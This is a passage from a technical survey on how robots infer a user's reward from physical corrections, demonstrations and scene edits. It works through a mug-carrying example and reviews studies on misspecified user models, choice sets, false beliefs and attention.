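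Bajcsy and colleagues derive this rule from the Boltzmann model with two additions. The modelled user dislikes effort as well as low reward, so they are less likely to want a path far from the planned one. The robot also starts with a bell-shaped prior centred on its original weights, with variance α. The step size α is therefore an assumption about how far the original weights are from the intended ones, and a small α assumes that the proxy is nearly right. The effort term doesn't depend on the weights, so it drops out of the update, and a harder push changes the weights more only because it bends the path further.

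To work in real time, the robot keeps a single best estimate of the weights instead of a full posterior. This seems to reduce performance only slightly when just one weight is unknown. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) simulated a small task of this kind and compared the single-estimate rule with a slower method that kept a probability for each of two possible values. Normalised regret was 0.62 for the rule and 0.55 for the slower method, and both did far better than a robot that learned nothing. With several unknown weights, though, a single estimate cannot represent the fact that two explanations fit equally well.

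### The mug robot blames everything

Suppose the mug robot sets off along path A in scene 1 and the user pushes it onto path B. The features change from (1, 1, 1) to (2, 0, 0), a difference of (1, -1, -1). With a step size of 0.5, the proxy weights (-1, 0, 0) become (-0.5, -0.5, -0.5).

Path A now scores -1.5 and path B scores -1, so one push is enough to make the robot go round. But the robot now penalizes the laptop and the vase equally, and it penalizes long paths only half as much as before. The user intended neither the vase penalty nor the smaller length penalty. They accepted a longer path to protect the laptop, but the rule treats the extra length as something they wanted.

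A smaller step size doesn't solve this. Path B overtakes path A only once the steps add up to more than a third, and by then the length weight has also risen by more than a third, no matter how many pushes it took.

In scene 2, the new weights give paths C, D and E the same score, -1, so the robot has no reason to choose D, the path the user wants. Suppose it takes C and the user pushes it onto D. The weights become (-0.5, -1, 0), which correctly removes the penalty for passing the vase. But the robot would still pass the laptop to avoid a detour of two and a half extra units, whereas a user with the "laptop" weights would take the detour.

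If the robot instead takes E and the user pushes it onto D, the weights become (-1, -0.5, 0). The length weight is correct again, but in scene 1 path A now scores -1.5 and path B scores -2, so the robot goes past the laptop again. The second correction has undone the first because the update rule doesn't check whether the new weights still explain what the user did earlier. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) makes the related criticism that earlier methods treat each push as an independent event, although the pushes a person makes during an intricate task are connected.

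### One feature at a time

The same group proposed a remedy in 2018. People find it hard to move a robot arm with many joints exactly as they intend, and someone who pulls a cup closer to the table may tilt it by accident. The remedy assumes that each push is meant to change one feature. The robot finds the feature that changed most, updates that feature's weight and leaves the others alone. Which feature changed most depends on the units, so Losey and colleagues first put the features on a common scale.

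For the mug robot, all three features change by one unit between A and B, so the rule has no basis for choosing among them. The table shows the result if it picks the same feature each time. Whichever feature it picks, the two paths in scene 1 tie after two corrections and B wins after the third.

| Feature picked | Weights after three corrections | Path in an empty room | Path in scene 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
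| Path length | (0.5, 0, 0) | The long one | E |
| Closeness to laptop | (-1, -1.5, 0) | The short one | D |
| Closeness to vase | (-1, 0, -1.5) | The short one | C |

Picking path length is the worst mistake, because the robot learns to prefer long paths everywhere. Losey and colleagues avoid this in their simulations by fixing the length weight in advance. Doing the same for the mug robot protects its length weight, but the laptop and the vase still tie. Even if the robot breaks the tie correctly, in favour of the laptop, the user still has to correct it three times before it takes path B.

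"Changed most" is a rough shortcut for asking which single weight, if it were different, would have led the robot to a path like the one the user wanted. Asking that directly doesn't break the tie in scene 1, because a large enough penalty on either object sends the robot along path B.

Updating one weight at a time does help with accidental changes. Losey and colleagues simulated a user who wanted a cup carried closer to the table but also tended to pull it towards their own body. This user corrected the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. When the simulated user pushed perfectly, the two rules performed the same.

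Both rules assume that the user's reason for pushing is among the robot's features. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) challenges this assumption.

### Two user studies

The first study tested whether learning from pushes is better than ignoring them. Ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, worked with a robot arm carrying a cup. The robot failed to keep the cup upright in one task, carried it too high above the table in another, and carried it over a laptop in the third. Each movement took 15 seconds. The participants did every task twice with a robot that learned from their pushes and twice with one that used impedance control and didn't learn from them.

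Participants pushed the learning robot with significantly less force and for less time, and its paths were closer to the ideal ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 5.10 for understanding what they wanted, compared with 1.70 for the other robot. It scored 5.10 against 1.25 for needing little correction, and 4.80 against 1.80 for collaboration. They didn't find it significantly more predictable, and one participant said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode".

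These are large differences for such a small study, but the tasks contained almost no ambiguity. Each task had only one unknown weight, so the robot couldn't attribute a push to the wrong feature. The experimenters also chose the intended reward themselves and showed participants the path to aim for. The study gives good evidence that a robot should learn from pushes, but it didn't test whether the robot can tell which of several features a push was meant to correct.

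The second study was closer to that problem. Twelve people, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, corrected a robot that could be wrong about the cup's angle, its height above the table or both. Losey and colleagues compared updating one weight at a time with updating all of them at once.

When both weights were wrong, updating one at a time produced final weights significantly closer to the intended ones. When only the height weight was wrong, the one-at-a-time robot was better at leaving the cup's angle alone but significantly worse at learning the right height. This may be because an accidental tilt was sometimes the largest change, in which case the robot would have ignored the height information in the same push.

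Across both tasks, the one-at-a-time robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction. Participants also rated it as better at learning what they meant and less likely to need a correction undone. But they didn't spend significantly less time or force on it, and the paths it followed were about as good overall. Losey and colleagues had told participants which rule the robot was using so that they wouldn't have to discover it during the task. Some participants may therefore have adapted their pushes to suit the rule, which an ordinary user might not know to do.

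### When the user steps in

Neither rule uses the timing of a push. On a longer route, the robot might pass the laptop first and the vase some seconds later. If the user lets it pass the laptop and grabs it just before the vase, that is some evidence that the vase is the problem, even if the corrected path would have avoided both.

In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested whether the timing of a correction helps a robot work out what the correction is for. They used data from 120 people who had supervised a robot arm as it put shaped blocks into matching holes. Participants could take hold of the arm whenever they liked, and they made 3,585 corrections. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following planned movements, some of which were deliberately slightly off target or aimed at the wrong hole.

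Wang and colleagues first trained a neural network to predict when a person would step in, given the robot's movement and the hole it was supposed to reach. They then gave every possible hole location the same prior probability and used Bayes' rule to find which locations best explained the moment the person stepped in. They compared three estimates of the hole's location: one based on timing, one based on where and in which direction the person first moved the arm, and one that combined the two.

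The timing of a correction helped the robot guess the person's intent early. For corrections made during the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the planned movement, an estimate that combined timing with position and direction was closer to the truth than one based on timing alone or on position and direction alone. When the test also included corrections from the last tenth, the combined estimate did worse than the one based on position and direction. By then the arm was usually close to the hole, so the robot could already infer the person's intent from where they grabbed the arm.

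Timing added nothing to the release point for finding the exact location, because participants usually let go of the arm very near the hole. Wang and colleagues suggest that timing may still help with more complicated tasks, where the end of a correction is less informative. The mug is such a case, since a user who pushes the arm round both objects doesn't let go of it at the laptop. But the study inferred a location, not reward weights, so its relevance to the mug is still a guess.

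The timing of a correction can also mislead. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), an experiment with 60 participants, examines three assumptions used in teaching robots from corrections: that people correct a robot only when it departs significantly from the objective, that they can predict accurately whether a correction is needed, and that they trade precision against physical effort. Wang and colleagues report from their earlier work that people tend to step in sooner when a robot seems more competent, and sometimes correct it unnecessarily. An early push may therefore partly reflect the user's impression of the robot rather than a concern about any particular object.

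### Learning from the moments before

A robot can also learn from what it was doing just before the user stepped in. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turn each correction into two sets of preferences. The first is the familiar preference for the corrected movement over the one the robot had planned. They compare the two movements either as a whole or at 30 matching points.

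The second set covers the time leading up to the correction. If the user became steadily less happy until they intervened, each moment was better than the one after it. In an alternative version, the robot is assumed to have done well for a while, reached a peak and then got worse. The method estimates when the peak occurred, since nobody recorded it.

From these preferences, a neural network learns to assign a value to each moment of the robot's behaviour. Wang and Fitzgerald tested it on 876 corrections from the same 120 people, leaving out any made in the last tenth of the movement. They measured how well the learned values identified the right hole and predicted the time until the next correction.

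In the runs used to choose between versions, comparing the corrected and planned movements point by point was best at identifying the hole. Its mismatch with the target distribution was 0.07, where zero is perfect. The steady-decline preferences came second, at 0.16. Comparing whole movements gave 0.70, presumably because averaging over a movement hides the places where the corrected and planned movements differ. The steady-decline preferences were best at predicting when people would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the point-by-point preferences.

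A model that combined the two sets did well on both tests, and kept doing well on people whose corrections it hadn't seen in training. But it wasn't significantly better on either test than the best model that used a single set. The combined model is therefore a safe choice for someone who needs both predictions, but these results are weak evidence that combining the sets improves prediction.

During training, the method also used the true location of each hole to adjust its estimates. A robot in someone's home would have no such record of what its user wanted. Wang and Fitzgerald also didn't use the learned values to control a robot, so we don't yet know whether doing so would reduce the number of corrections a user has to make.

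The added preferences wouldn't help the mug robot in scene 1 tell which object the user meant. The laptop and the vase stand together there, so moving the mug closer to one also moves it closer to the other. "It was getting worse" could therefore refer to either object, just as "B is better than A" could.

### Moving the laptop instead of the robot

When a user corrects a robot by pushing its arm, the arm takes a different path, which changes many features of the movement. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes having the robot repeat the same movement while the user rearranges the objects around it until the movement is acceptable. The length of the movement and the arm's posture stay the same, so they cannot explain the edit.

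Suppose that in scene 1 the robot keeps to path A and the user moves the laptop out of the way. The path's features change from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 1). Applying the rule for pushes to this difference gives weights of (-1, -0.5, 0), so only the laptop's weight falls.

We can also treat the edit as a choice. Suppose the user could have moved the laptop, the vase, both or neither with equal effort, and moved only the laptop. If β = 1 and the agent starts from the beliefs it held after the first demonstration of path B, the probability of "laptop" rises from 0.30 to 0.66. "Both" falls to 0.21 and "vase" to 0.03, while the proxy ends at 0.11. These probabilities are close to those after the user demonstrated path D in scene 2, but the edit doesn't require a demonstration in a second room.

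Ngui and colleagues' own method, FERRET, uses a different calculation. It learns a new feature from examples called traces, each of which starts in a situation the user strongly dislikes and ends in one they don't mind. The user can produce a trace by moving either the arm or the laptop away from the other. A neural network is then trained to output a number that falls along each trace, and the robot tries to avoid high values.

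In the most relevant test, a cup stood next to a laptop, and the robot had to avoid the laptop but not the cup. The laptop was then moved to check what the robot had learned. None of the models learned from movements of the arm to avoid the laptop itself. They all assigned a high cost to the area where the laptop and the cup had originally stood. From edits that moved the laptop away, one model learned a cost function close to the correct one.

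That model receives each object's type and its position relative to the robot's gripper. Two other models, which had to infer the relations between objects, spread the cost over too wide an area. An earlier method that FERRET builds on failed to connect the cost with the laptop at all. Scene edits therefore helped only when the model could represent what the edit had changed, and in the successful case somebody had already given the model "laptop" as a category.

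Ngui and colleagues also seem to go too far in claiming that no correction of the robot's movement can express a preference such as keeping a cup away from a laptop. In their simpler test, with no cup beside the laptop, every model eventually learned from arm movements to avoid the laptop. Demonstrating path D also works in the mug example once the vase stands elsewhere. Pushing the arm fails when the objects are together, and a scene edit works because it separates them.

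The evidence for FERRET is still limited. The researchers generated all the traces themselves, ran each test with five random seeds and left a user study to future work. They knew which object mattered and how to show it, so the results don't show whether an ordinary user would think to move the laptop, or would move only the laptop. They also plan to study edits that stop as soon as the movement becomes acceptable, which might show how strongly the user minds the laptop as well as that they mind it.

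Outside an experiment, people move laptops for many reasons, and a robot that treated every rearrangement of the table as a lesson would learn many things nobody meant to teach it. Ngui and colleagues' system partly avoids this because the user edits a virtual copy of the scene, presumably to teach the robot. The user also doesn't have to move the real vase.

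## What if the agent's model of the user is wrong?

A robot that assumes its user is teaching it every time they move a laptop has the wrong model of that user. The robot still needs some model, because it can infer a reward from behaviour only by assuming something about how people act on what they want. If that assumption is wrong, more evidence can make the robot more confident in the wrong reward.

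### A reason the agent doesn't know about

Suppose the mug robot cannot detect laptops. Its hypothesis space contains only the proxy and "vase", each with a probability of 0.5, but the user has the "laptop" weights. With β = 1, five demonstrations of path B in scene 1 make the agent 99.7% sure that the user minds the vase. The user then carries the mug along path D, past the vase, five times in scene 2. The agent ends up more than 99% sure of the proxy, which is the reward the user was trying to correct.

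Both candidates explain the user's choices badly. Someone who only wanted short paths would choose B five times in a row about once in 700 attempts. The agent can notice this if it estimates β from the choices instead of fixing it. Under either candidate, the ten choices are most probable at β = 0, where the user picks at random. Under "laptop", they become steadily more probable as β rises. If the user looks random under every reward the agent can consider, the user's actual reward may not be among them.

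Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) turn this into a method in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot keeps a joint probability distribution over the weights and β. Doubling the weights and halving β changes nothing, so they compare only sets of weights with the same overall size.

In a test of the method, 12 people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the right weights with a high β. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the probability spread over all the weightings at the lowest values of β.

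The method was less reliable when the participants began from a different position. They were still protecting their clothes, but some of their paths also stayed well away from the laptop. From one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the participant cared about the laptop. Scene 1 could mislead the agent in the same way, because choosing B repeatedly makes perfect sense under "vase". A low β suggests that something is missing from the list, but a high β doesn't prove that the list is complete.

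A low β can also be a false alarm. The robot's table feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every moment, so the best path dropped the cup to table height at once and kept it there. Most people instead lowered it gradually. A single demonstration was not enough for the robot to identify what the person wanted, although all 12 together pointed to the right feature.

### Learning less from a puzzling push

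A full distribution over weights and β takes too long to compute while someone is pushing the arm. In their 2018 paper, Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β from how efficiently a push changes the features the robot knows:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the push, u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k is the number of joints the user can push on. Suppose k is 7 and the push has a squared force of 10. The estimate is 3.5 if the gentlest alternative has a squared force of 9, but 0.5 if it has a squared force of 3.

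Someone who wants the cup lower will probably push straight down, which is efficient. Someone who wants the arm further from their body will push mostly sideways and may lower the cup a little by accident. A much gentler downward push would have lowered the cup as far as this sideways push did, so β̂ is small and the robot has reason to doubt that the person meant to change the cup's height.

The robot then scales its update by a number p between 0 and 1, which rises with the probability that a known feature explains the push:

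w_new = w_old + α · p · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

With p = 1 this is the ordinary rule for learning from pushes, and with p = 0 the robot learns nothing. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct one specified feature of a moving arm, to find out which values of β̂ go with which kind of push. They then estimated β̂ with that feature either included in the robot's list or left out. The estimates were significantly higher when it was included. Pushes about a missing feature still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things people didn't intend to teach it.

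In a user study, also with 12 participants, the robot carried a cup too high above the table or held it at the wrong angle. The robot had a feature for the fault in only half the tasks. When the feature was missing, scaling the updates led to significantly lower regret than learning fully from every push. When the feature was present, there was no significant difference, though a study this small could easily miss a modest one. Participants reported less unintended learning with the scaled updates, but they didn't feel the robot understood the task any better.

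That last result is unsurprising, because a robot that discounts a push avoids making the rest of its behaviour worse but doesn't fix the fault that made the user push.

### Adding the missing feature

To fix the fault, the robot needs a new feature. Bobu and colleagues point out that one correction is very little data for working out which of many possible features is missing. In feature-expansive reward learning, which Bobu, Wiggert, Tomlin and Dragan proposed in 2021, the robot asks for data about the missing feature alone. The user provides traces like those in FERRET, the scene-editing method, for example by guiding the arm from directly above the laptop to well away from it. The robot learns the feature from these traces, adds it to its list, and can then learn a weight for it from corrections.

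Learning one feature takes less data than learning a whole reward from raw sensor readings, because the robot keeps the features it already has. But as the FERRET tests showed, traces made by moving the arm may not separate the laptop from a cup beside it. The user also has to know what the robot is missing, which may not be obvious to someone who has only seen the robot do the wrong thing.

### Options the user never had

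A user can choose only from options they have noticed and can carry out. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught their eye and they never saw the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging or enjoys paying more.

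Suppose a chair blocks path D in scene 2, and the mug robot hasn't noticed it. A user with the "laptop" weights takes path E, the better of the two remaining paths. The robot assumes the user could have taken D, so it counts the choice of E as evidence that the user minds the vase. After one demonstration of B and ten such choices, the robot is 99% sure of "both". If it had known about the chair, the same demonstrations would have made it 97% sure of "laptop".

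Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four grid worlds containing lava and a goal. In each simulation, the person gave the best demonstration available to them, and the robot interpreted it using the wrong set of options. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the real options, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

| Was the best option open to the person? | Options the robot assumed | Average regret |
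|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | -0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | -0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row because the mistake often didn't change the robot's behaviour. The first two rows mirror each other because, as Freedman and colleagues prove, swapping the real set with the assumed one turns a loss into an equal gain if the person would make the same choice from either set. The average regret is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely, though individual cases can still go badly.

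The last row contains the catastrophic failures, with regret as high as 24.7. In one example, the person could choose between only two routes, both poor, and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava, the opposite of the truth. If the person chooses something that isn't on the list, the robot can at least detect its mistake and fall back on a safe policy.

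A more realistic bias also hurt the robot's performance. In a fifth grid world, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might when they hear the word "goal". The robot assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Wrongly including this one route led to a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes the catastrophic case less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend assuming a small one. In their example, a person steering a robot arm with a joystick wants to carry a cup of coffee upright but can't avoid tilting it. A robot that assumes the person could have made any movement will infer that they wanted to spill some coffee.

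They prove that, if the person always makes the best available choice, a robot that assumes the person had more options than they did can become certain of the wrong reward. At worst, a robot that assumes too few options learns nothing. It cannot rule out the right reward, because the best choice from a large set is still the best when some of the alternatives are removed.

The disagreement is partly about which users to expect. Extra options do little harm if the person can show the behaviour they most want, as the second row of the table suggests. If they can't, the extra options may include something they would have preferred, and the robot will wrongly infer that they rejected it. People who depend on assistive robots are often in this position, so Jonnavittula and Losey have the better advice for them. But learning nothing is safe only if the robot's existing behaviour is safe, and the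 mug robot, for example, would keep moving past the laptop.

Waiting for users to reveal their limits would take too long. If two movements are possible, their rewards differ by one point and β = 5, the chance that 50 demonstrations include the worse movement is at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey instead generate alternatives from the user's demonstrations by adding small errors, removing some joystick commands or holding the commands steadier. These alternatives should be within the user's abilities. If the user's path tilts the cup less than the alternatives do, the robot can infer that the user was trying to keep it upright.

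Ten students tested the method by each giving three to five demonstrations of three tasks. The experimenters made the arm hard to control, for example by making the cup tilt whenever the arm moved across the table. The method estimated the intended weights more accurately than one that assumed the students could make any movement, and it outperformed one that considered only small random errors. However, the students' limitations were artificial, and the settings for generating alternatives may need tuning for each environment.

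### Mistaken beliefs about the world

A user may have all the options the robot expects and still be wrong about their outcomes. Suppose the user wrongly thinks the robot has a loose grip, and demonstrates the long way round because they expect the mug to spill on the laptop. If they knew the grip was firm, they would be happy with path A. A robot that assumes the user knows its grip is firm will infer that they dislike having a mug near the laptop, and will keep taking unnecessary detours.

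Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that such a user acts almost optimally in the world as they imagine it. They first observe the user doing tasks with known rewards, then search for the beliefs that best explain the user's actions. They model the value the user sees in taking action a in state s as

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

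The average E is over the next states s′ that the user expects, which may differ from the real ones. The sum runs over the available actions, and the user takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). The reward R is known, so only the user's expectations are unknown. The algorithm adjusts these expectations to make the observed actions as probable as possible, with a penalty for any mismatch between the two sides of the equation for Q. For a new task with an unknown reward, the agent then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with the user's expectations in place of the real transition probabilities.

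Watching the user do one known task isn't enough to infer what they think their actions do. If the user is always heading for the same target, the algorithm can explain any behavior by supposing they think every action leads straight there. Tasks with different targets rule out that explanation. Reddy and colleagues also tried having the algorithm assume that the user expects only outcomes that some real action could produce. This helped when the user's beliefs were wrong in the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects when the errors varied from place to place.

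In a simulated grid, the user's controls were mixed up, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Standard inverse reinforcement learning couldn't learn the reward from this user's demonstrations unless it was given an estimate of the user's beliefs. Estimating the reward and the beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, and their actions made more sense for a slower version of the game than for the real one. Reddy and colleagues used this to build an assistant that works out where the player expects the craft to go next, then picks the action that will take it there. With the assistant, players crashed less and made significantly more successful landings. Their agreement that the game carried out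 their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The Lunar Lander experiment is good evidence that people's mistaken beliefs can be regular enough to learn. It is weaker evidence about learning rewards, because the assistant inferred the player's next move, while only the simulation tested reward learning. The craft also moved 30% more slowly with the assistant, which may have made the game easier even if the model of the player's beliefs was imperfect.

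### Teaching or just doing the task

A user who knows that the robot is learning may choose a path for what it will teach the robot. Researchers call users who do this "pedagogic" and users who simply do the task well "literal". In scene 2, paths D and E both avoid the laptop. A pedagogic user with the "laptop" weights would always show D, because E would leave the robot uncertain about the vase. A literal user with the same weights and β = 1 takes D about 71% of the time and E about 26%.

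A robot that wrongly assumes the user is teaching reads too much into E. It concludes that E must mean "both", because a user who didn't mind the vase would have shown D. If it also assumes the teacher is perfect, it rules out "laptop" after one mistake by the user. A robot that assumes a literal user and starts with all four candidates at a probability of 0.25 still gives "laptop" 0.23 after E, and later demonstrations can raise it.

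The opposite mistake does much less harm here. If a pedagogic user shows D five times, a robot that models the user as literal gives "laptop" a probability of 0.92, compared with 0.97 for a robot that correctly models the user as pedagogic.

Milli and Dragan argue in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) that the same asymmetry holds whenever the person and the robot share a common payoff. Their pedagogic person chooses the behaviour that works best with a literal robot, so the pair does at least as well as a literal person with a literal robot. The literal robot is the one that works best with a literal person, so replacing it with a robot that expects teaching cannot help that person. If the robot doesn't know which kind of user it has, it is therefore safer to assume a literal one.

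The argument holds only if the user teaches in a way that suits a robot that takes demonstrations literally. Someone who teaches the robot as they would teach a child might exaggerate, for example by carrying the mug much farther from the laptop than necessary, and the robot could infer that they prefer long paths.

### How much error can the inference tolerate?

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that assumes one rule linking rewards to behaviour while the user follows another. They judge the reward it infers from unlimited data by two standards: whether it has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

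The effect of a wrong model depends on how the agent assumes the user behaves. Results are highly sensitive to error if the agent assumes that the user is perfectly optimal, but the Boltzmann model is robust to at least moderate error. A model in which the user maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour is between the two in sensitivity.

The Boltzmann model can tolerate some error about how the user makes mistakes. Suppose a user takes the best action more often than any other, but their mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann pattern. A reward that reproduces their choice frequencies under the Boltzmann model must still rank their most frequent action highest, so the agent will act correctly in the same environment, though it will misjudge how much better that action is. An agent that assumes the user is perfectly optimal has to treat every mistake as equal to the best action.

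None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024) replace the pass-or-fail standards with a measure of distance between rewards, and find that even mild errors in either can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose a user is indifferent between one point now and some larger reward 100 steps later. If the user's discount factor is 0.99, the later reward is about 2.7 points, but an agent that assumes 0.98 will infer about 7.5 points.

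Potential shaping makes the problem worse. Shaping terms cancel only when they use the right discount factor. If the agent assumes 0.98 and the true factor is 0.99, a shaping term that would cancel at 0.98 leaves an error of one hundredth of the potential at every step. This error can be arbitrarily large because the potential can be any size.

These results concern the worst reward that fits, which an algorithm that prefers small, simple rewards may never choose. Other work is somewhat more encouraging. Skalse and Abate describe experiments by Chan and co-workers (2021) in which wrong models of the user led to large errors in the reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Hong and co-workers (2023) identify conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate object that this work assumes a single best-fitting reward,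 which rarely exists, and relies on a mathematical condition that nobody has shown to be typical.

For a robot in someone's home, a wrong discount factor is perhaps the most worrying error. Designers often choose the value for convenience, and it is hard to tell afterwards which value a person was using.

### Separating goals from errors

An agent could also try to learn how its user makes mistakes, instead of assuming it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that an agent cannot learn this from behaviour alone, even with unlimited data and a preference for simple explanations.

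A planner is the rule that turns a person's reward into behaviour. The agent sees only the behaviour, so it can explain the same choices with different pairs of planner and reward. For example, a user with the "laptop" weights, (-1, -3, 0), and β = 1 makes every choice in every room with the same probability as a user with the weights (1, 3, 0) and β = -1, because the two minus signs cancel in the Boltzmann formula. The second user loves long paths and having the mug near the laptop, but tends to pick whatever they like least. The same behaviour could also come from a perfectly rational user whose only goal is to do exactly what they did, or from a user with no goals who acts from habit.

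A preference for simplicity doesn't necessarily favour the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour. Any planner and reward that reproduce the behaviour must together contain enough information to specify it. Explaining the behaviour as pure habit requires almost nothing beyond that information, so no other explanation can be much simpler. The true explanation is probably more complicated, because it also has to separate the person's wishes from their weaknesses. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost no complexity, so simplicity can't distinguish someone who pursues a goal from someone who reliably acts against the opposite goal.

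The usual reply to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is to accept it and add an assumption about people that doesn't come from their behaviour. For example, requiring β to be positive rules out a user who picks what they like least. Reddy and colleagues assume that the rewards for some tasks are known and that the user's beliefs stay the same across tasks. Their algorithm could in principle run without known rewards, but they found that the beliefs were then usually too hard to learn, as one would expect from the argument.

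Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) likewise learned the planner and the reward in separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, met significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest what they call normative assumptions, such as treating a person's regret as a sign of a mistake.

The argument therefore still allows an agent to infer what the user wants, but the added assumption has to be true of that user. It seems safe to assume that people don't always do the opposite of what they want. It is harder to know what to assume about someone like Alice, who asks for avocado toast but eats cake, and a longer record of her meals won't settle the question.

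## Did the user not care, or merely not show it?

Some mistakes affect only one part of a task. Someone carrying a full mug may watch the laptop so closely that they forget about the vase. In scene 2 the user carried the mug along path D, past the vase, and the agent concluded that they probably didn't mind the mug being near it. But a user who does mind could have taken the same path because they forgot about the vase. If the agent mistakes forgetting for not caring, it will keep carrying mugs past the vase, and more demonstrations won't help if the user keeps forgetting.

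### Attention multiplied by weight

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe the problem by giving the Boltzmann model a separate rationality parameter for each feature:

P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁ · w₁ · φ₁(ξ) + … + βₖ · wₖ · φₖ(ξ))

Here βᵢ measures how consistently the user attends to feature i. When βᵢ is zero, the feature doesn't influence what the user does, however much they care about it. The weight wᵢ always appears multiplied by βᵢ, so we can infer only their product from demonstrations.

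Suppose a user's intended weights are (-1, -3, -3), so they care about the vase as much as the laptop. If their attention to every feature is 1, they take path E in scene 2 about 79% of the time and path D about 11%. If their attention to the vase falls to zero, the products of weight and attention become (-1, -3, 0), which are the "laptop" weights. They then take D about 71% of the time, just as an attentive user with those weights would.

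Moving the furniture separated the laptop from the vase, but it may not help here, because a user who forgets the vase in one room can forget it in the next. Not knowing a single β leaves only the scale of the weights uncertain. If each feature has its own unknown attention level, the agent also can't work out the ratio between two weights, and the best path often depends on that ratio.

This model can't distinguish a user who overlooked something from one who didn't care about it, but only because it treats inattention as a smaller weight. Real inattention may affect behaviour in other ways. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated 100 trajectories of a driver with limited attention, then searched for the rewards, randomness and discount rate that would best explain them if the driver had noticed everything. Even the best combination didn't capture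 the driver's behaviour. The scenario was chosen to show that this can happen, so the result is little evidence of how often an agent could recognise a real person's lapses in attention.

### Looking for features that vary

In Merker and colleagues' method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, the agent first looks for features the user may have neglected. If a user deliberately keeps the mug away from the laptop, the distance between them should be similar in each demonstration, but it will vary if the user ignores it. The agent therefore calculates the variance of each feature across the demonstrations and treats high variance as a sign of neglect.

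A feature's variance is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose an attentive user with the "laptop" weights and β = 1 makes many choices in scene 2. The variance is 0.03 for closeness to the laptop, 0.21 for closeness to the vase and 0.19 for path length. Path length varies almost as much as closeness to the vase, even though this user cares about length and not about the vase. This happens because they care about length only mildly and sometimes take the long path by mistake.

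The method therefore compares each feature's variance with the variances from simulated users. For every possible subset of the features, Merker and colleagues simulate a demonstrator who attends to that subset and ignores the rest, and record 20 demonstrations. They repeatedly draw ten of these at random and calculate each feature's variance. This gives each feature two reference distributions, one for when the demonstrator attends to it and one for when they don't.

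The agent then uses Bayes' rule to compare the possible sets of neglected features. For each set S,

P(S | variances) ∝ P(S) · P(variance of feature 1 | S) · … · P(variance of feature k | S)

The probabilities on the right come from the reference distributions, and the agent picks the most probable set. Multiplying them assumes the variances are independent once we know which features the user neglected. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated. In scene 2, for instance, the robot can avoid both objects only by taking a longer path.

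The simulated demonstrators also either pursue a feature very reliably or ignore it completely, so a mild preference falls between the two reference distributions. In the example above, the variance of path length would rise only from 0.19 to 0.25 if the user stopped caring about length, and ten demonstrations are too few to detect such a small difference reliably.

### Which features are worth asking about?

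High variance doesn't distinguish omission from indifference, since a user who doesn't mind the vase will also pass it at varying distances. A robot that asked about every high-variance feature would waste the user's time on things that don't matter to anyone. Merker and colleagues therefore have a language model, GPT-5.2, filter the features first. They describe the task to the model and ask whether a typical person would consider a given feature necessary. They instruct it to answer yes only if ignoring the feature would "commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome", and no if it is unsure.

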